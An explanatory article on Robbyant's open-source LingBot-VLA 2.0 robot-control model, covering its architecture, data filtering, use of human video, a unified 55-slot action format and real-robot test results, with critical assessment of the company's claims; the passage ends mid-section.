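# LingBot-VLA 2.0: Robbyant's open-source model for controlling many kinds of robot

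## What did Robbyant release, and what does such a model do?

LingBot-VLA 2.0 is an open-source neural network for controlling robots. It takes camera images, a written instruction and readings from the robot's joints, and it outputs movements. Researchers call such a network a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The developer, Robbyant, is a company within Ant Group, a Chinese payments firm that Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes as an Alibaba affiliate. Robbyant released version 2.0 in July 2026, a little over five months after version 1.0. Robbyant says the new version generalises better across robot bodies, which can differ in their arms, hands, joints, cameras and base.

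*From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a technical report dated 7 July, describes the model's design and the company's own tests. The public announcement followed on 8 July. Developers could already download the code from GitHub and the weights (the numbers set by training) from Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope, according to a Chinese news item from that morning, 快科技's *支持17家机器人厂商20多种构型 蚂蚁灵波LingBot-VLA 2.0正式开源* (2026). The model has 6 billion of these numbers, or parameters, and carries the permissive Apache-2.0 licence, according to Robbyant's Hugging Face page, *LingBot-VLA-V2*. Robbyant (2026) launched five other models that week: LingBot-Vision and LingBot-Depth 2.0 for spatial perception, LingBot-World 2.0 for real-time interaction, LingBot-Video for generating video, and LingBot-VA 2.0, which predicts video and actions together. These descriptions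 follow 紫牛新闻's *蚂蚁灵波LingBot-VA 2.0发布，具身原生全栈技术布局取得关键进展* (2026).

In its English press release, Robbyant (2026) claimed large gains over version 1.0 in three respects:

- Robot bodies covered. The training data comes from 20 robot designs by 17 manufacturers, including single arms, two-armed machines, and robots on wheels or on two legs.
- Body parts controlled. The model can move a robot's head, waist, hands and wheeled base as well as its arms.
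- Ease of deployment. Robbyant offers a version that it says is cheaper to adapt to a new job, and that responds in under 130 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

The engineers, Wu and colleagues, also put generalisation and the wider range of movable parts first, but their third improvement is training the model to predict the near future, and they do not list deployment cost. The "20 robot designs" are those in the training data. The company's published tests of version 2.0 cover four robot set-ups, so they do not show how well the model runs most of the 20 designs it learned from.

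### From an instruction to a movement

One of Robbyant's test tasks is taking a bowl out of a microwave. It comes from GM-100, a set of 100 real-robot manipulation tasks from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Wu and colleagues divide it into four steps for scoring: open the door, grasp the bowl, put it down on the table, and close the door. An instruction such as "take the bowl out of the microwave" doesn't spell out these steps, so the trained model has to supply the detail. Roboticists call the model the policy when it is choosing a robot's next movements.

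Suppose the robot has two arms, each with a gripper. Three cameras, one at the head and one on each wrist, take pictures at the same moment. The robot also reports the current angle of every joint and how far each gripper is open. Each movement that can be controlled independently, such as one joint turning, is a degree of freedom. A two-armed robot from the Chinese manufacturer AgileX has 14, six in each arm and one for each gripper, so it reports 14 numbers.

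The pictures and the instruction go into a vision-language model, a part of the network that has already been trained on very large numbers of images with text. It converts patches of the picture and pieces of the sentence into lists of numbers called tokens. Because of the earlier training, the tokens for the patch showing the bowl are already related to the token for the word "bowl", so nobody has to collect robot data to establish that link.

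A smaller part of the network, the action expert, then uses these tokens and the joint reading to generate an action chunk, which is a sequence of future positions produced all at once. In version 1.0, a chunk had 50 steps, or 50 rows of 14 numbers for the AgileX robot. The robot's own controller goes through the rows and drives the motors to move the joints to each position.

How long a chunk lasts depends on the robot. Wu and colleagues list a "policy frequency" of 30 for most of their robots and 15 for two of them. They give no unit, but it is presumably steps per second. At 30 steps per second, a 50-step chunk lasts about 1.7 seconds, which might be enough to bring a gripper to the door handle. Then the cameras take new pictures, the network produces another chunk, and the door starts to open. If the gripper slips off the handle, the next pictures show a closed door, and with a good policy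 the robot tries again. Longer chunks give smoother motion and require fewer runs of the network, but the robot spends longer acting on an old picture.

The policy learns from demonstrations rather than being programmed by hand. Most demonstrations are made by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the images, joint readings and movements. Training adjusts the network's weights until its output for the same images and instruction resembles what the person did.

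Training happens in two rounds. Pre-training comes first and is much larger, using data from many robots and tasks. Post-training then uses demonstrations from the particular robot and tasks it will be used for. Robbyant used 130 demonstrations per task in its tests of version 1.0. The model, which the company calls a "universal brain", is therefore mainly a shared starting point, and a buyer who wants a robot to empty microwaves should still expect to demonstrate the job.

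### Why a policy for one robot fails on another

If an engineer copied the microwave policy to a robot with a different design, the policy would most likely fail, even in the same kitchen, for several reasons.

- The joints do not match. A single Franka arm has eight degrees of freedom including its gripper. The Fourier GR-2, a humanoid with jointed hands, has 32 in Robbyant's data. A network with eight outputs has nothing to send to the other 24.
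- Even with identical joint counts, the reach can differ. On an arm with a longer forearm, the angles that closed the first robot's gripper around the bowl carry the gripper past it and into the back of the microwave.
- The policy has learned to connect patterns of pixels with movements, and those patterns depend on the camera. Mounting the head camera 20 centimetres higher, or fitting a wider lens, changes the picture of the same bowl at the same distance. The robots in Robbyant's data vary here too: one model has cameras that measure depth, and others have a stereo camera at the head.
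- Control rates differ. A policy that learned to move the arm one centimetre per step at 30 steps per second moves it at half that speed on a robot that runs at 15.

Robots also differ in weight, stiffness and motor lag, so two of them may move differently when given the same command. Version 2.0 still scored much higher on one robot than on another, and Wu and colleagues suggested body geometry, camera viewpoints and the matching of action formats as likely causes.

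The journalist 江 (2026) writes in *本体厂向上，大模型厂向下，蚂蚁灵波VLA2.0抢到机器人“大脑入口* that each new robot body, site or task often requires new data collection, retraining and on-site adjustment, and that this engineering work can use up what manufacturers save on cheaper hardware.

"Generalising across bodies" can mean two things, and the difference matters when judging Robbyant's claims. The weaker meaning is that one set of pre-trained weights is a good starting point for many robots, each of which still gets its own post-training. The stronger is that the model can control a robot that contributed nothing to its training data, which can only be tested on such a robot.

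### Version 1.0

Robbyant (2026) released the first LingBot-VLA on 28 January 2026. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* that it was pre-trained on about 20,000 hours of teleoperated work by nine kinds of two-armed robot. Human annotators cut the recordings into clips of single actions, and a vision-language model then wrote instructions for them.

The network combined Qwen2.5-VL, an existing vision-language model from Alibaba, with a new action expert. The two parts kept separate weights but exchanged information at every layer. The action expert could use the images, the instruction and the joint reading, but the exchange was restricted so that information about future actions could not affect how the network processed those inputs.

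To generate movements, version 1.0 uses a method called flow matching. In training, the program takes a recorded action chunk A and a block of random noise ε of the same size, picks a number s between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

mixture = sA + (1 − s)ε

The action expert receives this mixture along with the tokens, the joint reading and s, and learns to output A − ε, the direction from the noise to the real movement. In use there is no recorded chunk, so the program starts from pure noise and takes a series of small steps, each in the direction the action expert gives, until it reaches a usable movement. This works better than predicting an average when people do a task in more than one way. If half the demonstrators reach around the left side of a cup and half around the right, the average path runs straight into the cup, while flow matching can produce a path around either side.

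Robbyant's download page, *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, lists two variants of 4 billion parameters each, one with extra training on depth and one without. In the extra training, a form of distillation, the variant learned to reproduce the internal outputs of LingBot-Depth, Robbyant's model for estimating how far away things are. Robbyant hoped the robot-control model would misjudge fewer grasps if it represented distance better.

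The evaluation was unusually large for this field. Wu and colleagues collected 150 demonstrations of each GM-100 task on each robot and kept the best 130. They used the same data and settings to post-train LingBot-VLA and three competing models: π0.5 from the American company Physical Intelligence, GR00T N1.6 from Nvidia, and WALL-OSS from the Chinese company X Square Robot. Each model got 15 trials of each task on each robot. For a given task, all the models ran on the same physical machine, in random order.

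A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished every step within three minutes. The team also recorded a progress score, the share of steps completed. If a robot put the bowl on the table but left the microwave door open, it would get 75% for progress, but the trial would count as a failure.

Robbyant's publications give different numbers for how many kinds of robot were used. The paper's abstract and results table give three, which fits the totals. The 39,000 demonstrations work out to 130 for each of 100 tasks on three robots, and 22,500 trials is the number needed to test five models (the three competitors and both LingBot variants) on them. But another passage in the paper discusses results on a fourth robot, the two-legged Leju KUAVO 4 Pro, and the project page, Robbyant's *LingBot-VLA*, reports scores for all four. The average success rates are almost the same whether three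 or four robots are counted.

| Success rate (%) | GR00T N1.6 | π0.5 | LingBot-VLA 1.0 without depth | LingBot-VLA 1.0 with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot G1 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| AgileX | 3.3 | 17.2 | 15.5 | 18.9 |
| Galaxea R1 Pro | 14.3 | 14.1 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| Leju KUAVO 4 Pro | 6.5 | 12.9 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| Average, first three | 7.6 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 17.3 |
| Average, all four | 7.3 | 13.0 | 16.2 | 16.9 |

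WALL-OSS came last, at about 4%. On progress the depth variant averaged roughly 35%, against 27% for π0.5.

Version 1.0 led its competitors, and its lead over π0.5 is probably not luck, because each average covers thousands of trials. But it still failed about five trials in six, even after post-training on the tasks in the test. The averages also make the benefit of depth look clearer than it is, because the variant without depth did better on two of the four robots.

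Nvidia's GR00T was far behind π0.5 on three of the robots but level with it on the Galaxea R1 Pro. Wu and colleagues attribute the R1 Pro result to the large amount of data from that robot in GR00T's pre-training. If they are right, training on a particular body helps a great deal, and it is sensible to try adding more bodies to the training data. But this also complicates their own result, because all four test robots are among the nine that supplied LingBot-VLA's pre-training data. In its press release Robbyant presented the model as having strong "cross-morphology transfer capabilities". The test supports that only in the modest sense, since none of the bodies were new to the model, although the tasks were fairly new (about half of the basic actions in them were missing from the 100 most common in training).

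GM-100 is not a fully independent yardstick either. Kecheng Zheng, who led both LingBot-VLA projects, is also one of the benchmark's authors.

The team also ran smaller experiments. In simulation, on the 50 two-armed tasks of the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, the depth variant succeeded in 88.6% of trials in tidy scenes and 86.7% in scenes with random clutter, lighting and table heights. π0.5 scored 82.7% and 76.8%. These figures are far above the 17% on real robots, which is a good reason not to read too much into simulated scores. In a test of eight tasks on the AgiBot G1, LingBot-VLA did better with 80 demonstrations per task than π0.5 with 130.

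In the experiment most relevant to what came next, Wu and colleagues pre-trained the model on increasing amounts of data, from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and tested each version on 25 tasks. Success rates kept rising, with no sign of levelling off at 20,000 hours.

### What changed in version 2.0

In the version 1.0 tests, the team fixed each robot's waist and base in place, and every task happened on a tabletop. In their conclusion, they named single-arm and mobile robots as the next step. Version 2.0 largely follows that plan, with more data and more kinds of it. The network's action expert now uses a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks and only a few run for each input. The distillation now covers the near future as well as the present.

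| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | About 20,000 hours from robots | About 60,000 hours, of which 10,000 are video filmed from the viewpoint of people doing tasks |
| Robot bodies in the data | 9, all two-armed | 20, from single arms to humanoids |
| Parts the model can move | Two arms with grippers | Also jointed hands, head, waist and mobile base |
| Parameters | 4 billion | 6 billion |
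| Action expert | No mixture of experts | Mixture of experts in every layer |
| Distillation | Depth in the current images, in one of two variants | Depth and video features, for the present and for one action chunk ahead |
| Robbyant's real-robot tests | 100 tabletop tasks on each of three or four robots | Nine tabletop tasks on each of two robots, plus one mobile task on each of two other set-ups |

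Almost everything in the table grew, but testing on real robots shrank from 100 tabletop tasks to nine. For each robot, Robbyant post-trained a single policy on all nine tasks. It also reran version 1.0 under the same conditions, so any direct comparison between the two versions should use the results from this smaller test. The 17% from January is not a baseline for the July scores.

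## What data was the model trained on?

Wu and colleagues pre-trained version 2.0 on 60,000 hours of data selected from two larger collections. They kept 50,000 of about 90,000 hours of robot recordings and half of about 20,000 hours of egocentric video, which is filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task.

Discarding so much data makes sense because the model learns by imitating every recording it is trained on. If a faulty sensor records that an elbow jumped five degrees, training pushes the network towards producing the same jump.

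### Filtering the robot recordings

Robbyant's software first checks each recording for movement that is too abrupt to be real. One measure it uses is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. When a sensor records position at regular intervals, a program can approximate jerk by subtracting neighbouring values three times, which gives velocity, then acceleration, then jerk.

Suppose an elbow speeds up gently, and one of the seven readings is wrong by five degrees:

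| | Clean recording | With one bad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angle (degrees) | 10.0, 10.5, 11.2, 12.1, 13.2, 14.5, 16.0 | 10.0, 10.5, 11.2, **17.1**, 13.2, 14.5, 16.0 |
| Velocity (change in angle) | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 | 0.5, 0.7, 5.9, −3.9, 1.3, 1.5 |
| Acceleration (change in velocity) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 5.2, −9.8, 5.2, 0.2 |
| Jerk (change in acceleration) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5.0, −15.0, 15.0, −5.0 |

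An angle of 17.1 degrees is normal for an elbow, so a check on the angles alone would miss the error. It is obvious in the bottom row, where the jerk swings from −15 to 15 within two readings. Real movements never have a jerk of exactly zero, but a motor is very unlikely to produce a swing like that.

The software also computes Z-scores for velocity and acceleration. A Z-score is a value's distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. If the elbow's velocity averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.8 degrees per reading, the 5.9 in the table has a Z-score of about 7.4, which would be very rare in normal movement. The software discards the whole episode (one recorded attempt at a task) if the jerk or any Z-score passes a threshold.

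Wu and colleagues set separate thresholds for each robot and don't publish them. Separate thresholds make sense because a light arm can move in ways that a heavy one can't. The recording rate probably matters too. At 15 readings per second, each interval is twice as long as at 30, so three rounds of subtraction give values about eight times as large for the same movement.

The software also discards episodes in which the robot is almost always still, meaning that all the signals barely change for more than 95% of the recording. Idle time is a common problem when people steer robots remotely. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared two-hour samples of robot recordings and human video, and found that the robots moved less smoothly and spent much more time standing still than the people did.

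A recording can pass all these tests and still be useless if the pictures and the joint readings don't match. If the video lags 0.2 seconds behind the joint sensors, for example, the readings still look smooth, but each picture shows an earlier position of the arm, and the policy would learn the wrong movement for each picture. To find such errors, Robbyant's software uses a file describing the robot's parts and joints to work out where the arm should be at each recorded moment, then draws it over the video. Human annotators look for places where the drawn robot and the filmed one don't line up. They also remove videos that are blurred or missing frames, or in which the robot or its work is mostly hidden.

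Wu and colleagues do not say how many hours each test removed, or whether annotators looked at every recording.

### Turning human video into movements

Ordinary video doesn't include joint angles, as a robot's own logs do, so Robbyant has to work out the movements from the images. Sources of the footage include public datasets, Robbyant's own collection, and the companies Ant Digital Technologies and Genrobot.ai.

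A vision-language model first checks all the footage and removes unsuitable videos, such as those filmed by an onlooker, those in which the camera wearer only walks around, and those with nothing to handle. It also removes videos in which somebody else's hands are prominent, because training might otherwise connect what the wearer sees with what another person does. Because this filter runs first, Robbyant doesn't have to reconstruct movements from footage it would discard anyway.

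Some of the remaining videos already come with hand positions. For the others, the software makes two estimates:

- Camera movement. A technique called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) follows how fixed features of the scene shift from frame to frame, and infers where the camera was and which way it pointed.
- Hand pose. A second program estimates the position and shape of each hand relative to the camera, using a standard three-dimensional hand model called MANO.

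Together they give the path of each hand through the room. Robbyant then discards clips in which the estimated camera path accelerates suddenly, a hand jumps, or the hands are in positions impossible for a human body. It also requires a usable hand estimate in at least 20% of frames, which is a lenient minimum.

The software stores the hand paths in coordinates fixed to the room. During training it converts them to the viewpoint of the camera at the moment from which the model has to predict:

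hand position seen from camera(t), at time τ = T(t) × hand position in the room, at time τ

Here t is the current moment and τ is a moment in the near future. T(t) is the shift and rotation that turn room coordinates into coordinates measured from the camera at time t.

Suppose the camera is 2.0 metres east and 1.0 metre north of a corner of the room, 1.5 metres above the floor, and points north. A second later, the person's hand will be 2.2 metres east, 1.5 metres north and 1.1 metres up. Subtracting the camera's position puts the hand 20 centimetres to the right, 50 centimetres ahead and 40 centimetres down, which is what the model should learn to predict. If the camera pointed east, the rotation would put the same point 20 centimetres ahead and 50 centimetres to the left.

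T depends on the current moment t and stays the same for every future moment τ. If somebody holds a cup still while their head moves 10 centimetres to the right, their hand appears to drift 10 centimetres to the left when measured from the camera's position at each later moment. The model would then learn a movement that never happened. The hand stays still when measured from the camera's position at time t. Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use the same conversion in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, and explain that head movement would otherwise give the same picture many different correct answers.

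Reconstructing hand movements takes a lot of work, and a developer could skip it by training a model only to predict how the video continues. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) compared the two approaches on the same 1,000 hours of human video. Robot policies performed better when pre-training had included hand movements as well as video. The experiment used a world-action model, which predicts future video along with actions, so it supports Robbyant's choice only indirectly.

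### Labels from a vision-language model

The model also has to connect movements with words, so it trains on clips paired with written descriptions. People cut the recordings into clips for version 1.0, but for version 2.0 Robbyant used Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model from Alibaba, both to cut the clips and to write the descriptions. When a robot has several cameras, Qwen receives the overhead and wrist views together, which makes it easier to tell what the gripper is touching.

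For each clip, Qwen picks one label from a fixed list of 18, names the main object and writes a short instruction. It also writes one instruction for the whole video. Fifteen labels are actions on an object: move, push, pull, rotate, open, close, attach, detach, press, pour, stir, wipe, cut, fold and unfold. The other three are "transit" for moving an empty hand, "idle" for arms that stay still, and "other" for anything that doesn't fit. Robbyant leaves idle clips out of training.

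Two people dividing the same video into steps would probably divide it in different places, so Wu and colleagues set a rule. Grasping, carrying and releasing an object count as one subtask. A new subtask begins only when the object changes, the type of action changes, or a long pause marks the start of a new goal. For the microwave task, the labels might be "transit to the door", "open the door", "transit to the bowl", "move the bowl", "transit to the door" and "close the door". These labels treat grasping the bowl and putting it down as parts of a single "move", whereas the GM-100 scoring counts them as two steps.

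*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for labelling in this much detail. The team trained models on human video and robot data together. The models' errors in predicting a robot's movements grew when the team replaced detailed captions with a single verb and noun, and also when it left the recordings uncut. But detailed labels may not help if they are wrong, and Wu and colleagues don't report checking how often Qwen's are right.

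The labels are also unevenly distributed. "Move" and "transit" are by far the most common, while "cut", "fold" and "stir" are rare. Clips of the rare actions are much longer on average, so these actions make up a larger share of the hours than of the clips. Even so, a model probably learns less from a few long attempts at folding than from many short ones with different fabrics. A buyer who wants a robot to fold laundry will probably need to supply more demonstrations than one who wants it to move boxes.

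### What Robbyant has not published or tested

In their text and tables, Wu and colleagues give a total of 60,000 hours but don't break it down by robot. An even split would give each of the 20 robots 2,500 hours, but such collections can be very uneven. *Being-H0.5* (2026) describes a competing VLA that the BeingBeyond team pre-trained on about 14,000 hours of robot data and 16,000 hours of human video. It lists the hours for each robot, which range from 2,392 for the AgiBot G1 to fewer than 11 for an arm called the Cobotta. If Robbyant's data is similarly uneven, several of the 20 robot designs may have contributed very little. Outsiders also can't tell whether a weak test result on a robot comes from the robot's design or from a shortage of recordings.

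Wu and colleagues also don't report how often they sampled each source during training. Human video makes up a sixth of the hours, but developers can sample a source more or less often than its share of the hours. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, took 75% of their training examples from human video.

Robbyant also did not publish a test of what the filtering or the human video contributes. Its experiments compare ways of representing movements, ways of measuring error during training, and two designs for the action expert. To test the filtering and the human video, the company would have to train one more model on the unfiltered recordings and another on robot data alone, and each would be expensive at this scale. Comparing version 2.0 with version 1.0 can't isolate the effect of the data, because the network changed too. *RoboSeed* (2026), an outside evaluation, started from Robbyant's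 pre-trained weights instead of repeating the pre-training, so it doesn't measure these effects either.

### Does human video help a robot?

Other groups have tested whether human video helps their own models, usually with far less data. Most found that it does, but the size of the gain varies widely.

*ACE-Ego-0* (2026) is probably the closest comparison, since it describes a VLA pre-trained on both robot data and human video. On simulated tabletop tasks, the model succeeded in 65.4% of trials with neither source, 68.3% with robot data, and 72.8% with both. For the 72.8% result, its developers gave less weight to human clips with unreliable movement labels. Without that weighting, the success rate was 69.2%, hardly better than with robot data alone. Robbyant filters out the worst clips, but Wu and colleagues describe no such weighting for the rest.

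Li and colleagues also found that accurate hand positions matter, this time on a real robot arm. They trained policies for six tasks with a small number of robot demonstrations, and then added 28 hours of cooking video:

| Training data | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 12.0% |
| With human video, hand positions estimated from one camera | 24.7% |
| With human video, hand positions measured from several cameras | 41.5% |

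The single-camera program in that study misplaced the joints of the hand by an average of 186 millimetres. After correction for the hand's overall position, rotation and size, the error was only 16 millimetres. The program therefore estimated the hand's shape well but its location poorly, and a robot needs the location to reach for something. Robbyant doesn't name the program it used or say how much of its human video came with measured positions.

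Li and colleagues also found that success fell to 17.5% when human and robot movements passed through the same input and output layers, even with the accurate hand positions. People and robots move differently enough that the network needed some separate parts for each. Version 2.0 puts both kinds of movement into the same 55-number format, and Wu and colleagues mention no separate layers for human data.

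The benefit also depends on how much robot data a model already has, although the results seem at first to conflict. In Li and colleagues' experiment, human video added about 30 percentage points when robot demonstrations came from three settings, but only about 12 when they came from ten. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that more robot data made human video more useful. For each of four tasks, they trained π0.5 with a few added hours of human video showing something absent from the robot data, such as a new kitchen or a new way of sorting eggs. Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%, and accuracy at sorting eggs by colour rose from 57% to 78%. With little or no robot pre-training, the same videos didn't help, and they may have hurt performance on one task.

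The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations of the task, and having more of these reduces the need for other data. Kareer and colleagues varied the range of robot data in pre-training, which seems to help a network match the actions of a human hand to those of a gripper. If so, Robbyant's 50,000 hours of data from 20 robots are a good foundation for using human video. But Kareer and colleagues added small amounts of video for chosen tasks after pre-training, whereas Robbyant mixed 10,000 hours of general footage into pre-training.

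Estimates of how useful an hour of human video is compared with an hour of robot data differ even more. *HumanNet* (2026) found that 1,000 hours of human video were about as good a starting point as 100 hours of robot data, or slightly better on some groups of tasks. At that rate, Robbyant's 10,000 hours of human video would add the equivalent of only about 1,000 hours to its 50,000 hours of robot data.

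Ma and colleagues got a much more favourable result for human video when they pre-trained a world-action model on 5,000 hours of either human video or robot data. On tasks absent from post-training, the model's error in predicting recorded movements was about 20% lower after pre-training on human video. On familiar tasks, the two were nearly equal. They credit the greater variety of the human video and the faster pace at which people work. One hundred hours of human video contained about 45,000 movements, compared with 8,000 in the same amount of robot data. In tests on real robots, they compared the human-video model only with one that had no such pre-training.

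Pre-training of any kind may also matter less once a buyer retrains the model for a particular job. In *Being-H0.5*, the BeingBeyond team gave its model five demonstrations of each simulated task. Pre-training raised the average success rate by 25.8 points when the team kept the parts that read images and text fixed during retraining. The gain was 4.6 points when the team retrained the whole network, and 1.0 with all the groups of tasks combined. These gains come from the entire pre-training mixture, so the share due to human video is unknown.

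Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of human video more carefully by changing only the amount of it and keeping the robot data fixed. They had filtered about 18,000 hours of raw footage down to fewer than 2,000, discarding a much larger share than Robbyant did. In simulation, their VLA's success rate was 38.3% with 1% of the filtered video and 43.8% with all of it. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so the difference is 13 successes and could be luck, although a world-action model in the same study improved by a similar amount.

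Their results also suggest that human video teaches wrist movements more reliably than finger movements. As the amount of video grew, the VLA's error in predicting where the wrist would go fell by 20% on recordings from a real two-armed robot and by 15% on a simulated one. Errors in finger position did not fall consistently. Robbyant's human data may not cover fingers. Wu and colleagues list 14 numbers for it at each moment, which fits the position and rotation of two hands, and none for finger joints. If so, version 2.0 had to learn finger control entirely from robot data. Only four of the 20 robot designs in that data have jointed hands.

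## How does one model control twenty kinds of robot?

The robots in version 2.0's training data have between 8 and 32 degrees of freedom, but a neural network has a fixed number of outputs. Wu and colleagues therefore write every robot's movements as a row of 55 numbers. Each position in the row, or slot, belongs to a particular part of the body. If a robot lacks that part, Robbyant's software fills the slot with a placeholder, called padding.

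The format covers both the robot's current state and its next movements. The state is a single row, and an action chunk is a table with 55 columns and one row per future step.

### What goes into the 55 slots

The Franka arm is one of the two simplest robots in the data, and the Fourier GR-2 humanoid is the most complex. They use the slots as follows:

| Part of the body | Slots | Franka | Fourier GR-2 |
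|---|---|---|---|
| Arm joints | 14 | 7 filled, 7 padding | 14 filled |
| End-effector pose | 14 | 7 filled, 7 padding | 14 filled |
| Grippers | 2 | 1 filled, 1 padding | 2 padding |
| Hand joints | 12 | 12 padding | 12 filled |
| Waist (4), head (2) and mobile base (3) | 9 | 9 padding | 6 filled, 3 padding |
| Reserved for future use | 4 | 4 padding | 4 padding |
| Total | 55 | 15 filled, 40 padding | 46 filled, 9 padding |

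Wu and colleagues give only a combined figure of six for the GR-2's waist, head and base, so it isn't clear which three of those nine slots hold padding.

The Franka fills 15 slots with only 8 degrees of freedom because the format describes each arm twice. The arm-joint slots hold the angle of every joint, and the end-effector slots hold the pose (position and orientation) of the gripper or hand. Position takes three numbers, and orientation takes four, in a notation called a quaternion. Three angles would be enough to describe orientation, but they can jump, for example from 359 degrees to 0, when the gripper has barely turned.

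Joint angles determine the pose, but an arm with seven joints can hold the same pose with different joint angles, just as a person can hold a cup still while raising and lowering their elbow. The angles therefore carry information about posture that the pose leaves out.

The pose slots can also hold hand positions from human video, which comes without joint angles. A person and a robot reaching for the same bowl can produce similar numbers if both sets of coordinates are measured from the same point. Positions in human video are measured from the camera. Wu and colleagues don't say which point they use for robots, but robot software commonly measures from the robot's base. If Robbyant's does too, the same value means "50 centimetres in front of the camera" in a human video and "50 centimetres in front of the base" in a robot recording.

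Giving slots fixed meanings prevents mix-ups between robots. If the software packed each robot's joint readings from left to right, the eighth number would be the gripper on a Franka but the first joint of the other arm on a GR-2. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar format with 72 slots and specifies that a missing joint's slot stays empty while later joints keep their places. Wu and colleagues state that an arm uses six or seven slots, but they don't say which slot a six-jointed arm leaves empty.

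Even with such a rule, two joints that share a slot may behave differently. Turning the third joint by ten degrees might lift the gripper on one arm and swing it sideways on another, so the network still has to learn what each joint does on each robot. The pattern of padding in the state probably helps it tell some robots apart, but many two-armed robots fill the same slots.

Padding can also distort training. A Franka recording has 15 real numbers per step and a GR-2 recording has 46, so adding up the errors across slots would give the GR-2 about three times as much influence. Alibaba's Qwen team avoids this in *Qwen-VLA* (2026) by leaving padding out of the error and averaging over only the numbers a robot uses. Wu and colleagues don't explain how they weight the slots.

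### The 20 robots, and what "whole-body" means

In its press release, Robbyant (2026) promises "highly coordinated whole-body control". How much of the body that covers depends on the robot. The table below gives the degrees of freedom that Wu and colleagues used in training:

| Robot | Arms | Grippers or hands | Waist, head and base | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Single-arm* | | | | |
| Franka | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
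| Flexiv Rizon 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| *Two-armed* | | | | |
| AgileX | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| ARX Lift2 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| UR7e | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| *Half-humanoid* | | | | |
| AgiBot G1 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Galbot G1 | 14 | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| Moz1 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Realman Rs-02 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| Galaxea R1 Pro | 14 | 2 | 7 | 23 |
| Galaxea R1 Lite | 12 | 2 | 3 | 17 |
| Astribot S1 | 14 | 2 | 9 | 25 |
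| Zerith H1 | 14 | 2 | 7 | 23 |
| *Humanoid* | | | | |
| Leju KUAVO 4 Pro | 14 | 2 or 12 | 5 | 21 or 31 |
| Tienkung | 14 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| QingLong | 14 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| MagicBot Gen1 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Unitree G1 | 14 | 12 | 0 | 26 |
| Fourier GR-2 | 14 | 12 | 6 | 32 |
| AgiBot A2 | 14 | 12 | 2 | 28 |

The data from nine of the 20 robots includes no waist, head or base movements. Three of them, the Tienkung, the QingLong and the Unitree G1, are humanoids. The Unitree G1's "whole-body" data covers only two arms and two hands. Only the Astribot S1 fills all nine body slots, and Robbyant chose it for one of its two mobile tests.

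The other mobile test used ARX arms on an AgileX chassis. The table lists no base movement for either company's robots, so the policy must have learned to drive that base from its post-training demonstrations, perhaps helped by data from other robots.

There are no slots for leg joints, and the four reserved slots couldn't hold the 12 or so joints that two legs typically have. Balancing also usually requires faster corrections than a policy can make at 15 or 30 steps per second, so a walking robot would need a separate controller for its legs. The three base slots might send that controller a direction and a speed, but Wu and colleagues describe them only as a "mobility signal". The data does include two-legged robots, as the press release says, but the model didn't learn to walk from them.

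The twelve hand slots also limit each hand to six joints, so a hand with more would have to use the reserved slots or link some of its joints.

The press release credits 17 manufacturers by name, but the robots in the table come from 18, since AgiBot and Galaxea supplied two designs each and every other company supplied one. The press release omits Universal Robots, the Danish maker of the UR7e. Eight of the nine robots used for version 1.0 are also in the new table. The ninth was a two-armed Franka set-up used by Wu and colleagues, while the new table has a single Franka arm.

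### Four choices, tested on real robots

The format leaves open what kind of number the network should predict. Wu and colleagues compared several options on four GM-100 tasks: scanning a barcode, squeezing ketchup, scooping rice and taking a bowl out of a microwave. One configuration scored 55.0 and appears in all four comparisons:

| Choice | Shared configuration | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Relative: 55.0 | Absolute: 33.7 |
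| Type of control | Joint angles: 55.0 | End-effector pose: 56.0 |
| Normalisation | Mean and standard deviation: 55.0 | Minimum and maximum: 47.5; percentiles: 47.4 |
| Measure of error | L2: 55.0 | L1: 46.4 |

Wu and colleagues call these average success rates, but they may include partial credit. With joint control, barcode scanning scored 58.7% and ketchup squeezing 41.7%. If only complete successes counted, the closest possible scores in 15 trials, the number Robbyant used for each condition in its mobile tests, would be 60.0% and 40.0%. But the scoring divides barcode scanning into five equal steps and ketchup squeezing into four, so 15 trials would have 75 and 60 steps. Completing 44 of the 75 gives 58.7%, and completing 25 of the 60 gives 41.7%.

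If that reading is right, each average comes from 60 trials. In a pass-or-fail test of that size, two equally good policies would differ by at least eight or nine points about a third of the time, and by at least 21 points only about once in fifty. Partial credit makes the averages somewhat steadier. Even so, only the advantage of relative targets is fairly unlikely to be due to chance.

### Relative targets vary less

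An absolute target is the angle a joint should reach. A relative target is how far it should move from where it is now. Suppose the microwave stands in a slightly different place in each of four demonstrations, so the robot's elbow starts at a different angle each time:

| Elbow angle now | Angle one second later (absolute target) | Change (relative target) |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 38° | 8° |
| 50° | 61° | 11° |
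| 70° | 79° | 9° |
| 90° | 102° | 12° |
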